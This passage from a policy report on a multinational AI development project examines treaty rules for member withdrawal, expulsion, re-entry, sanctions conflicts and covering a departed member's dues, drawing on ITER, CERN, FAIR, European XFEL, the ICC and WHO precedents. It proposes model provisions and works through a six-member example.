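A harder problem is that D also knows the timetable. If giving notice means losing access, D may copy what it wants before it does so. The check on the previous six months might reveal the copying but could not undo it, so strict limits on everyone's access during normal operation matter more than anything the project does on the day of notice. The project can also reward early notice, for instance by licensing an older model only to a member that completes the full twelve months.

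A duty to disclose rival plans could provide an earlier warning. Article XIV of the Intelsat treaty (Government of Malta copy) required members to consult the organisation before building or using separate satellite systems for public telecommunications. For international services, one purpose was to avoid significant economic harm to the shared system. The organisation had six months to respond but could only make recommendations, and systems built solely for national security were exempt. In an AI project, the duty would need to cover government systems, because they are the most likely to precede a hostile exit.

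The timetable would work less well if A withdrew. The others could stop sending A new files on the first day, but they could not keep A's engineers away from machines in A's territory, so they would have to move the newest training run to B and C. A's notice would therefore give the others valuable time but much less security.

*Model provision: From the day of notice, the departing member shall have no vote and no access to new restricted work, but shall continue its agreed payments and supplies until it leaves.*

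### Property, debts and continuing duties

ITER and CERN both make it hard for a departing member to take value out. ITER's members owe their full share of construction even after they leave. If CERN is dissolved, only the states that are members at the time share any surplus. CERN's convention also dissolves the organisation if its membership falls below five. The same rule would dissolve a six-member project after the second departure, so a project that size should lower the number if it copies the rule.

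For the worked project, the **settlement of assets and debts** must specify who owns the equipment and which bills the departing member shares. How much it pays is calculated separately. If the project owns all the chips, D has nothing to remove. A host's departure is harder to settle, because the project may own machines it cannot collect. The treaty could require the host either to let the project remove the machines or to buy them at an independent valuation.

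*Model provision: The project keeps its equipment wherever it stands, and the departing member shall pay its share of commitments that the project made before receiving notice.*

The treaty must list the **duties that survive** a withdrawal, because under Article 70 a departing state is otherwise free of future obligations. These duties should include secrecy and the agreed limits on use. ITER's members give one another permanent, royalty-free licences to use what they invent for the project in public fusion research, and these licences remain valid on both sides after a withdrawal. The remaining members of an AI project would also need to keep using the departing member's inventions, but they should not give it permanent rights to their most dangerous methods.

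ITER also has a useful rule on trade secrets. A member that supplies equipment that depends on its confidential knowledge must ensure that the organisation has a permanent licence to use that knowledge, including any manuals, to operate, maintain and repair the facilities. A similar licence for D's chip-factory machines could shorten the 36 months needed to replace them. However, ITER's treaty does not oblige members to transfer technology against their own export laws, so the project should obtain the manuals at the start, while D is still willing to permit it.

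*Model provision: Secrecy, limits on use and the project's licences to use the member's inventions and manuals continue after withdrawal.*

### Suspension and expulsion

CERN's rule on arrears would be far too slow for an AI project. A member loses its vote only when it owes more than the current year's and previous year's dues combined. Under this rule, A could withhold two years' dues, or $16 billion, and still vote. Intelsat suspended a member's rights automatically when a payment was three months late. Because the suspension didn't require a vote, a dominant member could not block its own.

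The automatic rule needs an exception for a member that wants to pay but cannot. CERN's council can let such a member keep its vote if two-thirds of all members agree that the cause is beyond its control. Suspension should not release a member from its duties, or a government could misbehave in order to stop paying. Intelsat's suspended members kept all their obligations. The treaty should also bar members from suspending their own participation, as Russia announced it was doing in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States.

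For a suspected leak of secrets, three months is too long. The project's security office could cut off access at once, and the other members could review its decision within two weeks.

*Model provision: A member loses its votes and restricted access when a payment is three months late, or when three of the other members find that it has endangered the project's secrets, but keeps all its duties.*

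Petropoulos and colleagues note that international institutions often lack adequate rules for disciplining and expelling members, and cite Russia's veto at the United Nations as an example. Expulsion also depends on the voting rule. If the worked project weighted votes by budget share and required a two-thirds majority, the other five members could never expel A, because they would hold only 60 per cent of the votes. If each member instead had one vote, as at CERN, then B, C, E and F could expel A even if D sided with A. All four would have to agree, so A could block its expulsion by winning over one of them.

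An expelled member should owe at least as much as one that leaves voluntarily. Otherwise a government could escape the minimum term by deliberately breaking a rule and waiting for the others to expel it. Intelsat treated an expelled member as having withdrawn, and the member still had to pay its share of earlier commitments. Expulsion should take effect immediately, because a member that has passed secrets to outsiders should not get a year's notice. However, the others might never expel A, since they would bring the $83 billion loss on themselves.

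*Model provision: Four of the other members may expel a member for a serious breach, after hearing its defence, and expulsion shall not reduce what it owes.*

### Disputes and re-entry

CERN's members must take unresolved disputes about the convention to the International Court of Justice unless they agree on another method. ITER relies on consultation and mediation, and its members go to arbitration only if both sides agree. ITER's mediator must call a meeting within 30 days of a request and finish within another 60. Access restrictions should therefore stay in place during a dispute, because D might otherwise watch the project complete an entire training run in those 90 days.

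Binding arbitration suits disputes that money can settle, such as how much D's share is worth. If the arbitrators find that the project wrongly restricted D, they can award compensation. For claims over stolen secrets, the members should agree in advance on arbitrators with security clearances.

*Model provision: Three arbitrators shall decide any dispute about withdrawal within 120 days, and all limits on access remain in force until they do.*

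A state may later want to return, as Spain did to CERN and the United States did to ITER. CERN and ITER both require every existing member to approve an admission. CERN also charges newcomers a special contribution towards past capital spending, and uses the money to reduce the other members' dues. This charge discourages a state from leaving while the others pay for construction and returning when the results are ready. If D were away for two years while the project spent $30 billion on hardware, its 10 per cent share of that spending would be $3 billion. The members might accept less to get D's machines back, much as CERN let Spain return on reduced fees.

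Approval by four members seems a better condition for **re-entry** than unanimity, which would let one member block a useful return or demand a favour for allowing it. D should return as an ordinary member, with a new minimum term and without any special rights it had as a founder. It should also wait for access to the most sensitive work, since it may have joined a rival project while away. The wait would matter little if the project mainly needed D's machines, but if the project wanted D back for its researchers, D might not accept the wait.

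*Model provision: A former member may rejoin with the approval of four members, on paying its share of capital spending during its absence, and shall have no access to restricted work for one year.*

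## Resolving conflicts between sanctions, export controls and the treaty

Sanctions can stop members from working together even when nobody has left the project or broken its rules. The treaty obliges members to share chips, money and models, while one member's law forbids it to deal with another because of a dispute that may have nothing to do with AI.

### One shipment and one payment

Suppose that, in the worked project, A sanctions C over a border war. A company in A is about to ship $300 million of chips to C's data centre. C has just sent its quarterly dues of $750 million, which pass through a bank in A because the project keeps its accounts in A's currency. A's customs officers stop the chips, and the bank freezes the money.

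| Party | What it does | Position under A's law | Position under the treaty or its contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's government | Bans the shipment and the payment | Applies its own law | Breaks its duty to supply the project |
| Chip company in A | Does not deliver | Obeys | Breaks its contract, unless the contract excuses illegal deliveries |
| C's government | Sends dues that never arrive | Not bound | Unclear, because it has paid but the project has received nothing |
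| Bank in B | Refuses to take C's dues instead | Probably not bound, but afraid of A | May break its contract with the project |

C's case shows a gap in the rule that automatically suspends a member whose payment is three months late, because A could take away C's vote by freezing C's money. The treaty should therefore count dues as paid on time if a member has sent them but another member's law blocks them. B cannot easily replace the shipment with spare chips, since American-style export controls would also cover any chips B sent to C.

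### Which rule prevails

Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its own law to justify breaking a treaty. The only exception, in Article 46, is for a state that joined the treaty in obvious violation of a fundamental domestic rule about who may make treaties. A is therefore in breach, even if its customs officers had no choice.

This gives the other members a claim against A but does not get them the chips. A's courts may well apply A's sanctions law over the treaty, as American courts do when a later act of Congress conflicts with an earlier treaty. If the UN Security Council ordered the sanctions, A's duty to impose them comes before the treaty, because the UN Charter puts members' duties under it above their duties under other treaties.

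Many treaties also contain a security exception. The main world trade agreement lets a state take measures "it considers necessary" for its essential security in wartime or another international emergency. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel held, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, that judges may check whether such an emergency exists. The United States maintains that each state decides this for itself. On the US reading, A could stop any shipment without breaking the treaty. ITER has a narrower rule, under which members need not transfer technology if doing so would break their own export laws, but in an AI project this would still cover most of the important technology. A fairer rule would let A withhold an item but make it pay for the consequences.

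*Model provision: A member whose law stops a contribution may withhold it, but shall pay the project's cost of replacing it.*

International organisations usually have immunities that protect their property, archives and official acts from the courts and authorities of states that have accepted those immunities. A state that has accepted the project's immunities should not seize the project's bank account. But immunity doesn't oblige any bank to open an account for the project, and it doesn't bind states outside the project that never agreed to it.

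Some sanctions also reach third parties who deal with the target. Suppose B's bank earns $5 million a year from the project, but each year it serves the project it has a 1 per cent chance of losing business in A worth $2 billion. The expected loss is $20 million a year, so the bank does better by refusing. B could forbid the bank to comply with A's sanctions, but this would change the bank's decision only if it expected to pay more than $15 million a year in penalties. The project could instead offer the bank another $15 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the project's budget, although a cautious bank might refuse at any price.

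### How Russia stayed in ITER

Russia contributes 9.1 per cent of ITER, and ITER's rules do not let the other members expel it, according to Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*. Leave Russia's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor* reports that the EU's energy commissioner confirmed in July 2025 that Europe could not exclude Russia. A ban on all dealings with Russian state bodies would therefore probably break the EU's commitments.

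The European Union avoided a conflict between its sanctions and the ITER agreement by writing an exemption into the sanctions. Article 5l of Regulation 833/2014, as in force in June 2023, prohibits EU and national programmes from supporting Russian bodies under state control, but exempts cooperation under the ITER agreement by name (European Union, 2023). Other articles let national authorities approve particular contracts and engineering services for civil nuclear cooperation.

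Grigolli and Piacentini (2023), in *The Role of Nuclear Activities for Civil Purposes*, explain that a company relying on an automatic exemption must judge for itself whether it qualifies, and bears the blame if it is wrong. An official approval moves most of that risk to the authority, provided the company gave correct information. They add that the regulation never defines "civil nuclear capabilities". Engineering drawings for a power station might help a weapons programme, and nobody can check what happens to them in Russia. Naming ITER removed some of this doubt.

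The exemption allowed shipments of important parts to continue. Research Professional News' *France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war* reports that a 200-tonne magnet coil, built under the supervision of Russia's state nuclear company, left St Petersburg for France after a wait. SpaceWar reports that ITER's director-general has admitted the tensions caused "some difficulties". The EU adopted its 20th package of sanctions on Russia in April 2026, but Russia was still a full member of ITER that September.

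Critics consider this a loophole. European Pravda's *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере* (2026) summarises the argument of Olena Lapenko of DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank. She argues that membership gives Russia advanced technology with possible military uses, and that ITER's immunities weaken sanctions enforcement. She cites CERN's break with Russian institutes as proof that the obstacle is political will rather than law. The comparison is only partly convincing, because CERN could let a cooperation agreement expire in 2024, whereas Russia is a full member of ITER under a treaty whose initial 35-year term runs until 2042.

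An exemption also cannot save a partnership that the partners have abandoned. The EU regulation allowed authorities to approve help with supplying up to 5,000 kilograms of rocket fuel for the ExoMars lander. The regulation still contained that clause in June 2023, more than a year after ESA had suspended the mission.

### How NASA went on buying Soyuz seats

The Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000 banned American payments to Russia for the International Space Station unless the president found that Russia was acting to stop the spread of weapons technology to Iran. The president never made that finding. In 2004 he announced that the Space Shuttle would retire in 2010, which would leave Russia's Soyuz as the only way for American astronauts to reach the station.

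The Congressional Research Service's *The International Space Station and the Iran Nonproliferation Act (INA)* calls the result "a classic policy dilemma". The United States could hardly use the station without Soyuz, but Russian organisations were still spreading weapons technology. Congress put the station first and allowed payments to Russia until the end of 2011 in the *Iran Nonproliferation Amendments Act of 2005*. It did this several years before NASA became completely dependent on those payments.

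The exemption kept running out before NASA had a replacement for Soyuz. In 2008, NASA asked for one that would last as long as the station or until American crew vehicles were flying, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA’s Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act*. Congress preferred fixed dates. *NASA Wins Extensions For Buying Soyuz Seats, Enhanced Use Leasing* reports that Congress extended the exemption by another five years in December 2019, in a spending bill for transport and housing. The exchange of seats without payment, which began in 2022, made the matter less pressing.

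Congress was more careful in its 2017 sanctions law against Russia. The U.S. Code's *Exception relating to activities of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* bars the government from imposing any sanction under that law that "directly or indirectly impedes" certain Russian supplies. Because Congress enacted the exception with the sanctions, NASA did not have to ask for relief later.

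### The sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. It has 125 member states, not including the United States. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14203 in opposition to the Court's investigation of American personnel and its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026) explains that the order lets the government freeze the American property of anyone abroad who supplies goods or services to a sanctioned person.

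The United States first sanctioned individual judges and prosecutors, then sanctioned the Court itself on 9 October 2026. The same day, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) issued four general licences, which permit some dealings without individual applications. The broadest, valid until 7 April 2027, lets members pay their dues and lets the Court pay salaries and rent. The others cover telecommunications and business software, pensions, and the detention of nine people. None covers judges or officials under individual sanctions.

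Steptoe warns member states not to count on a renewal, because the State Department has tied the broadest licence to progress on American demands. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls this condition an ultimatum. Some diplomats have discussed protecting sitting heads of state from prosecution, but *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026) reports that members had no concrete proposal to amend the Court's statute.

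Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* reports that the Court had spent months preparing for sanctions by replacing Microsoft products with open-source software, ending a contract with a French insurer and paying part of its staff's 2026 salaries early. Japan, its largest contributor, paid its dues early. Banking is the most urgent problem, and one option is for the European Central Bank to handle the Court's money. The sanctions have also delayed medical care for victims by more than a year, because a partner organisation withdrew from the work.

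European suppliers are under pressure too. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) explains that banks outside the United States may drop the Court because they fear losing access to the American banking system. Human Rights Watch is not neutral on this, since it and three other groups sued in August to overturn the sanctions regime.

The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with the foreign sanctions it lists. Al-Haq, a Palestinian rights group that is itself under American sanctions, argues in *Defending Justice* (2025) for adding the American order to that list, but concedes that governments have made limited use of the statute. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the European Commission to act before the licence expires. On 4 December the EU's justice commissioner still would not say whether the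 Commission would do so, according to News' *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions* (2026). So far, the Commission has published a notice telling European suppliers to keep serving the Court.

The ICC case differs from the other two because the sanctions come from a non-member and target the organisation itself. It is the best guide to what might happen to an AI project that excluded the United States, or to the five remaining members of the worked project if A left on hostile terms.

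### Five remedies

| Remedy | Russia in ITER | Soyuz seats | International Criminal Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions enacted before they are needed | Worked, because the EU put one in the ban itself | Worked, but needed repeated renewal | A hostile non-member has no reason to grant one |
| Duty to seek licences | Useful for contracts that the exemption does not cover | Little use, because the law had to change | Does not bind a non-member |
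| Suspending sharing but not membership | Might have met the critics' worry about technology | Would have stopped the flights | Irrelevant, because no member is the target |
| Blocked payments in escrow | Of limited use, because Russia supplies mostly equipment | Russia would probably not have flown astronauts for frozen money | Would not pay salaries or rent |
| Suppliers from several jurisdictions | Slow and expensive for unique magnets | Worked once SpaceX could fly crews | Worked for software, but banking is still a problem |

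**Exemptions enacted in advance** look most promising when the sanctioning state is a member and wants the project to continue. A government will grant an exemption more readily before a crisis, when it doesn't look like a favour to an enemy. The exemption should name the project, as the EU's exemption names ITER, and last as long as the project does. The sanctioning state's legislature could still repeal it.

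*Model provision: Before the treaty takes effect, each member shall exempt the project's listed payments, supplies and services from its future sanctions.*

**A duty to seek licences** covers what the exemption leaves out by obliging A's government to support licence applications as well as accept them. Individual licences are possible even under hostile sanctions. For example, an association of prosecutors applied to OFAC in April 2025 and received *License No. ICC-EO14203-1370890-1*, which is valid until June 2027. The worked project can run for 12 months without new chips from A, so a licence granted within a year would cause no delay, but one that took 15 months could cost $1.5 billion.

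*Model provision: A member whose law blocks a contribution shall apply for every available licence within 14 days and decide its own licences within 60.*

**Suspending sharing without ending membership** limits the breach to the items that A's law forbids. C would lose access to new chips and restricted research but keep its duties, its seat and its vote on other matters. The suspension should not count as a punishment and should end when the sanctions do. A could misuse the rule by sanctioning any member that voted against A, so the other members should review the suspension every six months.

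*Model provision: Sanctions by one member suspend only the sharing that they forbid, and do not affect the other member's remaining rights and duties.*

**Escrow** means that a neutral holder keeps the money until the dispute ends. It protects C's record as a paying member, but the project cannot spend the money meanwhile, so two years of sanctions would leave it $6 billion short. OFAC's *General License No. 1* (2025) requires payments to sanctioned ICC officials to go into frozen, interest-bearing accounts in the United States. An escrow account in A would similarly leave A in control of the money, so the members should choose one elsewhere and in another currency.

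*Model provision: Dues that sanctions block count as paid when the member deposits them in an agreed account outside the sanctioning state.*

The project should arrange suppliers from more than one jurisdiction for office software, insurance and banking before it needs them, since doing so costs little. An account at a central bank in B or E would be safer than one at a commercial bank, which has more to lose in A. Diversifying suppliers does not work for advanced chips, because American law applies to nearly all of them.

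*Model provision: The project shall keep working bank accounts, insurance and business software from suppliers in at least two members.*

### Why an AI project would find exemptions harder to obtain

Fusion was an easy case because ITER has not produced energy yet and its magnets have little military use. AI models, however, can help find targets or break into computer networks. The University of Liège (2026) lists restricting Russia's access to battlefield technology among the aims of the EU's April sanctions. Exempting an AI project would directly undermine that aim.

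The case for an exemption also depends on what crosses the border. Russia mostly sent hardware to ITER and sold NASA a service, so the exemptions let the sanctioning side receive things it needed. C would instead want to receive chips and models from A, which could later stop shipments but could not recall a copied model. Political support would also be weaker, since A's voters may see less reason to give a hostile state a better model than to buy an astronaut a seat on a spacecraft.

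There is also no clear category of civil AI to exempt. Lawyers already struggle with the term "civil nuclear capabilities", even though a power station is a visible building with a known purpose. AI is harder to classify because the same model weights can serve a hospital and an army. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models made no exception even for allies.

A narrow exemption is more realistic. A might agree in advance to let C pay its dues, receive spare parts for cooling and power, and exchange information about dangerous faults in the models. None of these would give C much military help. Exemptions for new chips, weights and training methods are much less likely, and the members should plan to do without them.

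### Keeping a sanctioned member inside

There is a reasonable case for keeping C in the project even when A would rather expel it. C hosts a fifth of the project's computing capacity, and its engineers know how to run a very large cluster. While C remains a member, it has to admit inspectors and has something to lose by cheating. If expelled, C would keep the machines and the know-how but have fewer reasons to cooperate.

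However, the other members see only what C declares to the project. Russia's membership of ITER, for example, gives the other members no right to inspect Russian weapons laboratories. C could pass every inspection while running a secret military programme elsewhere, and its staff would keep learning from their colleagues in the project. Lapenko's objection also has some force, because membership of a prestigious project can make an aggressor look like a normal partner.

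Whether to keep C in the project depends on whether the others learn more about C than C learns from them. Suspending the sharing of restricted work while continuing inspections improves that balance, but C would probably expel the inspectors if it got nothing in return. If A's law allowed it, the project could let C keep using an older model as a controlled service. F hosts no computing, so there would be little to inspect, and the case for keeping it in the project would rest mainly on its data and researchers.

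## Paying for a departed member's share

When a member leaves, or sanctions cut it off, its dues stop but the project's leases, salaries and chip orders continue. Somebody has to pay more, or the project has to do less. The treaty should settle this in advance, because after a departure each remaining member will want the others to pay.

### What the others would owe

If the remaining members share the missing dues in proportion to what they already pay, every share rises by

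*lost share / (1 − lost share)*.

In the worked project, D pays 10 per cent of the budget, so its departure would raise the other members' dues by 0.1/0.9, or 11 per cent. A's departure would raise them by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The table gives amounts in billions of dollars over the three years remaining after a departure at the end of the second year.

| Member | Dues still to pay | Extra if D leaves | Extra if A leaves |
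|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 2.67 | — |
| B | 12 | 1.33 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 1.00 | 6 |
| D | 6 | — | 4 |
| E | 6 | 0.67 | 4 |
| F | 3 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 6 | 24 |

A $10 billion reserve would cover D's dues and leave $4 billion, half the cost of replacing D's chip-factory equipment. If A left, the reserve would fall $14 billion short of covering A's dues, leaving nothing to replace data centres.

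### Two German laboratories with a Russian shareholder

FAIR, the Facility for Antiproton and Ion Research, is a particle accelerator under construction in Darmstadt. *Umgang mit den Mehrkosten im Rahmen des Projektes Facility for Antiproton and*, the German government's 2024 answer to questions from the opposition, gives Russia's share as 17.45 per cent, or €252.8 million. In March 2022 the other European shareholders suspended cooperation with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine (FAIR 2022). Russia paid nothing that year. It has since resumed payments, but they fall short of its share, according to FAIR's *Bilanz zum 31.12.2025*. The German government classified its answer about the size of the shortfall.

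Part of the gap is in the budget for starting up the machine. The shareholders approved €93.85 million for 2026, but FAIR can use only €77.57 million because the rest is blocked Russian money. The managers ranked the start-up tasks and are doing what the remaining money allows, rather than replacing the missing €16.3 million. The shortfall will grow once the accelerator is running, since Russia's share of the estimated operating costs would be about €42 million a year. Talks with Russia in 2025 produced no agreement.

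Germany did pay a much larger sum, but it was for cost overruns. In March 2023 the federal government and the state of Hesse promised about €518 million to keep construction going, which brought the total budget to about €3.3 billion, according to GSI's *Council decides about progress of the FAIR project* (2023). Russia has paid nothing towards the overruns. Germany expected the other partners to contribute too, but their treaty does not oblige them to. A year later, Romania, Slovenia and Finland had confirmed €42.5 million between them and paid €11.7 million. By the end of 2025 Germany was providing 81 per cent of the project's cash.

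The partners also decided to build a smaller version first. They postponed two storage rings and an extra linear accelerator. Three buildings will get only safety equipment and whatever keeps them structurally sound until they can be finished. Rising costs probably explain more of this than Russia's missing money does.

European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, was in a stronger position because it was already running and had savings. Russia holds a 26 per cent share. It provided about €38.7 million of the €145.7 million operating budget for 2023, according to Lobbyregister (2024), the German parliament's register of lobbyists. Russia kept paying after the invasion, although the laboratory no longer admitted researchers from Russian institutions.

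Russia's payments were held up only in late 2024, when the United States sanctioned Gazprombank, which Russia used for its transfers. European XFEL's *Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2024* records that Russia had the money ready but nobody had yet found a safe way to send it. The laboratory received 82 per cent of that year's dues and wrote down the debt of one shareholder it does not name.

European XFEL still delivered a record amount of beam time in 2024. It held €171 million in cash, more than a year's budget, and in February 2025 its managers expected to cover any funding gap through 2026. Germany had also outlined how it might help. Part of the cash was unspent operating money that the laboratory had saved for upgrades, so a long gap would take money from future research.

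FAIR dealt with the missing start-up money by doing less, and European XFEL had savings to fall back on. If such measures fell short, Germany would be the most likely to cover the gap, as the host and largest shareholder of both laboratories. A host has a strong motive to pay because it would otherwise be left with a half-finished or idle machine. In the worked project, A is the largest host and payer, so if A left, the project would lose the member most likely to cover the gap. Smaller gaps are easier to absorb. For example, SWI swissinfo.ch reports that CERN needed another 40 million Swiss francs to replace Russian contributions to an upgrade of its main accelerator.

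### The World Health Organization after the American exit

The United States gave notice to the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2025 and left on 22 January 2026. When Congress approved American membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided that the country paid what it owed for the current year. The United States nevertheless left owing about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025, and the WHO had no practical way to collect the money.

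The dues were only a small part of the loss. The United States had given the WHO nearly $1.3 billion in 2022–23, most of it voluntarily, so even full payment of the arrears would have replaced only about a fifth of that amount. The members cut the budget for 2026–27 by 21 per cent, from the $5.3 billion first proposed to $4.2 billion, and the WHO planned to reduce its staff by nearly a quarter by mid-2026. Other donors were cutting aid at the same time, so the American exit does not explain the whole reduction.

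In May 2025 the members also raised their compulsory dues by 20 per cent. They had planned since 2022 to raise dues in stages, so this increase was probably easier to agree on than a new charge to cover the American share. An AI project should agree on any increases early and raise nearly all of its funding through compulsory dues, because it cannot claim a voluntary gift from a member that has left.

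### Where the money could come from

The next table compares seven instruments in the worked project. It assumes that the project had signed $20 billion of contracts before the member gave notice, that each member had promised a callable contribution equal to a tenth of its five-year dues, and that the treaty capped automatic increases at 8 per cent.

| Instrument | Who bears the cost | If D leaves, with $6 billion missing | If A leaves, with $24 billion missing |
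|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fund | All six members, in advance | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Callable contributions | The remaining members | $9 billion | $6 billion |
| Capped automatic increase | The remaining members | $4.3 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Exit payment | The departing member, if it pays | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Sale of the vacant share | The new member | Up to $6 billion | Up to $24 billion, if anyone can afford it |
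| Borrowing | The remaining members, or the lenders if they default | Probably $6 billion | Doubtful |
| Smaller project | Everyone who wanted the full version | Spending falls to match income | Spending falls to match income |

A reserve is the most dependable option, because the money is already there. It need not be expensive. If the members borrowed at 4 per cent and the reserve earned 3 per cent in safe bonds, a $10 billion reserve would cost them $100 million a year. The difficulty is political, because a parliament may object to leaving billions unspent and managers will want to use the money for overruns. The treaty should therefore restrict the reserve to replacing lost contributions and make a departing member forfeit what it paid in.

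Callable contributions, which development banks rely on heavily, avoid leaving money idle. Members of the World Bank's main lending arm have paid in less than a tenth of its capital and promised the rest in case the bank cannot pay its creditors. If one government fails to pay, the bank can ask the others for more, up to the limit of each one's promise. But the bank has never made such a call, so nobody knows how quickly governments would pay. The promises would also be weakest when an AI project most needed them, because A's departure would probably take its own $4 billion promise with it, leaving $6 billion. A cash reserve would still hold the full $10 billion.

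Automatic increases work in a similar way, but a formula sets the amount and nobody has to decide to call for the money. They avoid separate negotiations with each partner, which FAIR had to hold because its partners had no duty to pay more. Each legislature should approve the maximum increase when it approves membership.

Selling the vacant share brings in new money, and European XFEL has done something similar. According to Cramer, in *Russia's invasion has upended the politics of Europe's largest research facilities*, Russia's €250 million for construction filled a gap left by Spain, Italy and other countries, which had reduced their commitments after the 2008 financial crisis. Russia's money later got stuck.

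A sale can also be slow. Spain decided to join European XFEL after all, and by early 2025 it had met every payment condition but still needed all the other shareholders' countries to ratify its entry. An AI project's treaty could approve a list of possible buyers in advance. Forethought proposes that the project sell part of its equity in stages to finance successive training runs. A state already negotiating for a later stage might then take over a vacant share sooner, though it would bargain hard if it knew the project was short of money.

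New money may also come with conditions. Poland offered FAIR €43.2 million but tied it to an experiment outside the project's first stage. Poland confirmed an extra contribution only in July 2025, as GSI's *Important decisions on the commissioning of the FAIR facility* (2025) reports. FAIR then approved the first purchases for that experiment.

A project can sell a member's share only if that share is vacant. Nilsson (2026) still lists Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, among FAIR's nine shareholders, and idw still counts Russia among the twelve countries that have signed European XFEL's convention. Neither laboratory can offer Russia's share to anyone else while Russia keeps it. An AI project could let a new member temporarily take over a share once the original member's payments were a year late, and keep it if the original member did not catch up within another year.

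Borrowing works better when a payment is late, as at European XFEL, than when it will never arrive. If the project borrowed $6 billion to replace D's money at 5 per cent interest and repaid it over four years, the average life of its chips, it would pay about $1.7 billion a year, or $6.8 billion in all. Without the loan, the members would pay $2 billion a year for three years, so borrowing would make little difference to their annual bills. A longer loan would reduce the annual payments further, but the members would still be repaying it after scrapping the chips.

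### Collecting an exit payment from a state

If the project had signed $20 billion of contracts before notice of withdrawal, D's 10% share would be $2 billion and A's 40% share would be $8 billion. A state that has decided to leave may refuse to pay. Arbitrators can rule against it, but courts in most countries will not seize a foreign state's embassies, military equipment or central bank reserves to pay a debt unless the state has waived its immunity. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to the former owners of the oil company Yukos, who were still trying to collect the money more than ten years later.

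Departing states do sometimes pay. When Britain left the European Union, it agreed to a settlement that its government first estimated at £35–39 billion. Britain had a reason to pay because it wanted a trade agreement with the EU. D might pay for a similar reason if it wanted continued access to a model, but A would need little from its former partners.

Security is more reliable than a promise to pay, and a deposit is the simplest kind. If each member deposited one year's dues, D's $2 billion and A's $8 billion would exactly cover their exit payments in this example. The deposit should be held outside the member's territory and in a currency other than its own. It also has to be separate from the reserve, or the project might spend D's deposit on another member's departure.

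A member could instead pledge assets it already holds abroad, such as government bonds in B, and waive its immunity for them in writing. This ties up less new money, but B would have to be willing to enforce the pledge. In December 2025, EU governments chose to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead of lending against the Russian reserves they had frozen. Belgium, which held most of those reserves, had feared it would face the legal and financial consequences. B might hesitate for the same reason, especially if the assets belonged to A.

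If a departing member forfeits its share of the property, the project doesn't have to collect money from it. When a government leaves the World Bank's lending arm, the bank buys back its shares, but it can withhold the payment while the government still owes it money and use that payment to settle the debt. By the end of the second year, D would have paid $4 billion into the AI project. If its share of the property were then worth half of that, the project could count the $2 billion it owed D toward D's exit payment. No money would have to cross a border, but the project would receive no cash, so it would still need another way to pay its bills until it could sell the share.

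### How one departure can cause the next

Higher dues can push out members that would otherwise stay. Suppose D leaves, and the remaining members will accept increases over their original dues of at most 10 per cent for F, 15 per cent for E, 30 per cent for C and 50 per cent for B.

| Latest member to leave | Original shares that remain | Increase for those still paying | Next member to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
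| D | 90% | 11% | F |
| F | 85% | 18% | E |
| E | 75% | 33% | C |
| C | 60% | 67% | B |
| B | 40% | 150% | None, because only A is left |

In this example, the loss of a member that paid a tenth of the budget ends the joint project, although most of the other members would have accepted the first increase in their shares. The members' spending limits are invented, and none of the cases above clearly shows one withdrawal leading to others by raising the remaining members' shares. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would follow the United States out of the WHO, but its reasons were political. The danger is still plausible, since Spain left CERN when it could not afford its share of a growing budget.

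An 8 per cent cap on increases would stop the chain at the first step. The five remaining members would pay $58.3 billion over the last three years instead of the $54 billion they originally owed. The project would be $1.7 billion short of its $60 billion plan, which it could cover from the reserve or, without one, by cutting spending by 3 per cent. F would also know from the start that no combination of departures could cost it more than $240 million extra in those three years, whereas without a cap A's departure alone would cost it $2 billion.

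Members have an incentive to understate what they can pay so that they get a low cap. This is a reason to build up a reserve as well, but a low cap is still better than one so high that F withdraws.

A cap leaves a funding gap, so the members should also agree beforehand on a **smaller fallback plan**. Otherwise the managers may keep all the contracts running until the cash is gone. If A left, the other five would pay $38.9 billion under the cap, and the reserve would raise this to $48.9 billion. Replacing A's half of the computing would cost $15 billion, leaving about $34 billion for everything else. The smaller project might drop one of two planned training runs, keep the existing models in service, and finish the buildings and power supply for a new data centre without filling it with chips. FAIR's partly equipped buildings are a precedent for this last measure. Safety testing should be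 among the last activities the project cuts.

The change of plan should happen automatically when expected income falls below an agreed level. If it needed a vote, members would have a reason to delay in the hope that someone else would pay. The smaller version must also be worth its price to each remaining member, which is less certain for an AI model than it was for ITER's cheaper reactor. The members might set a minimum budget below which they would close the project in an orderly way and share what was left.

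### When money cannot buy chips

All of these instruments raise or save money, which helps only if someone will sell the project what it has lost. If A left and refused export licences, the other five could have the full $24 billion and still wait years for chips. Even a willing supplier may have sold its output months ahead, or may raise its prices when it learns how urgently the project needs to buy.

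The project could therefore hold part of its reserve as computing capacity. Petropoulos and colleagues list renting out computing capacity as a possible source of income for their European laboratory. If the worked project normally rented out a tenth of its machines on three-month contracts, it could take them back when a member left. Losing C's data centres would then reduce the computing available for the project's own work by 11 per cent instead of 20. If A left with its half, taking back the rented machines in B and C would increase the computing left for the project's own work by a ninth. The project would lose the rent when it was short of money, and it would have to keep the tenants well away from its own models.
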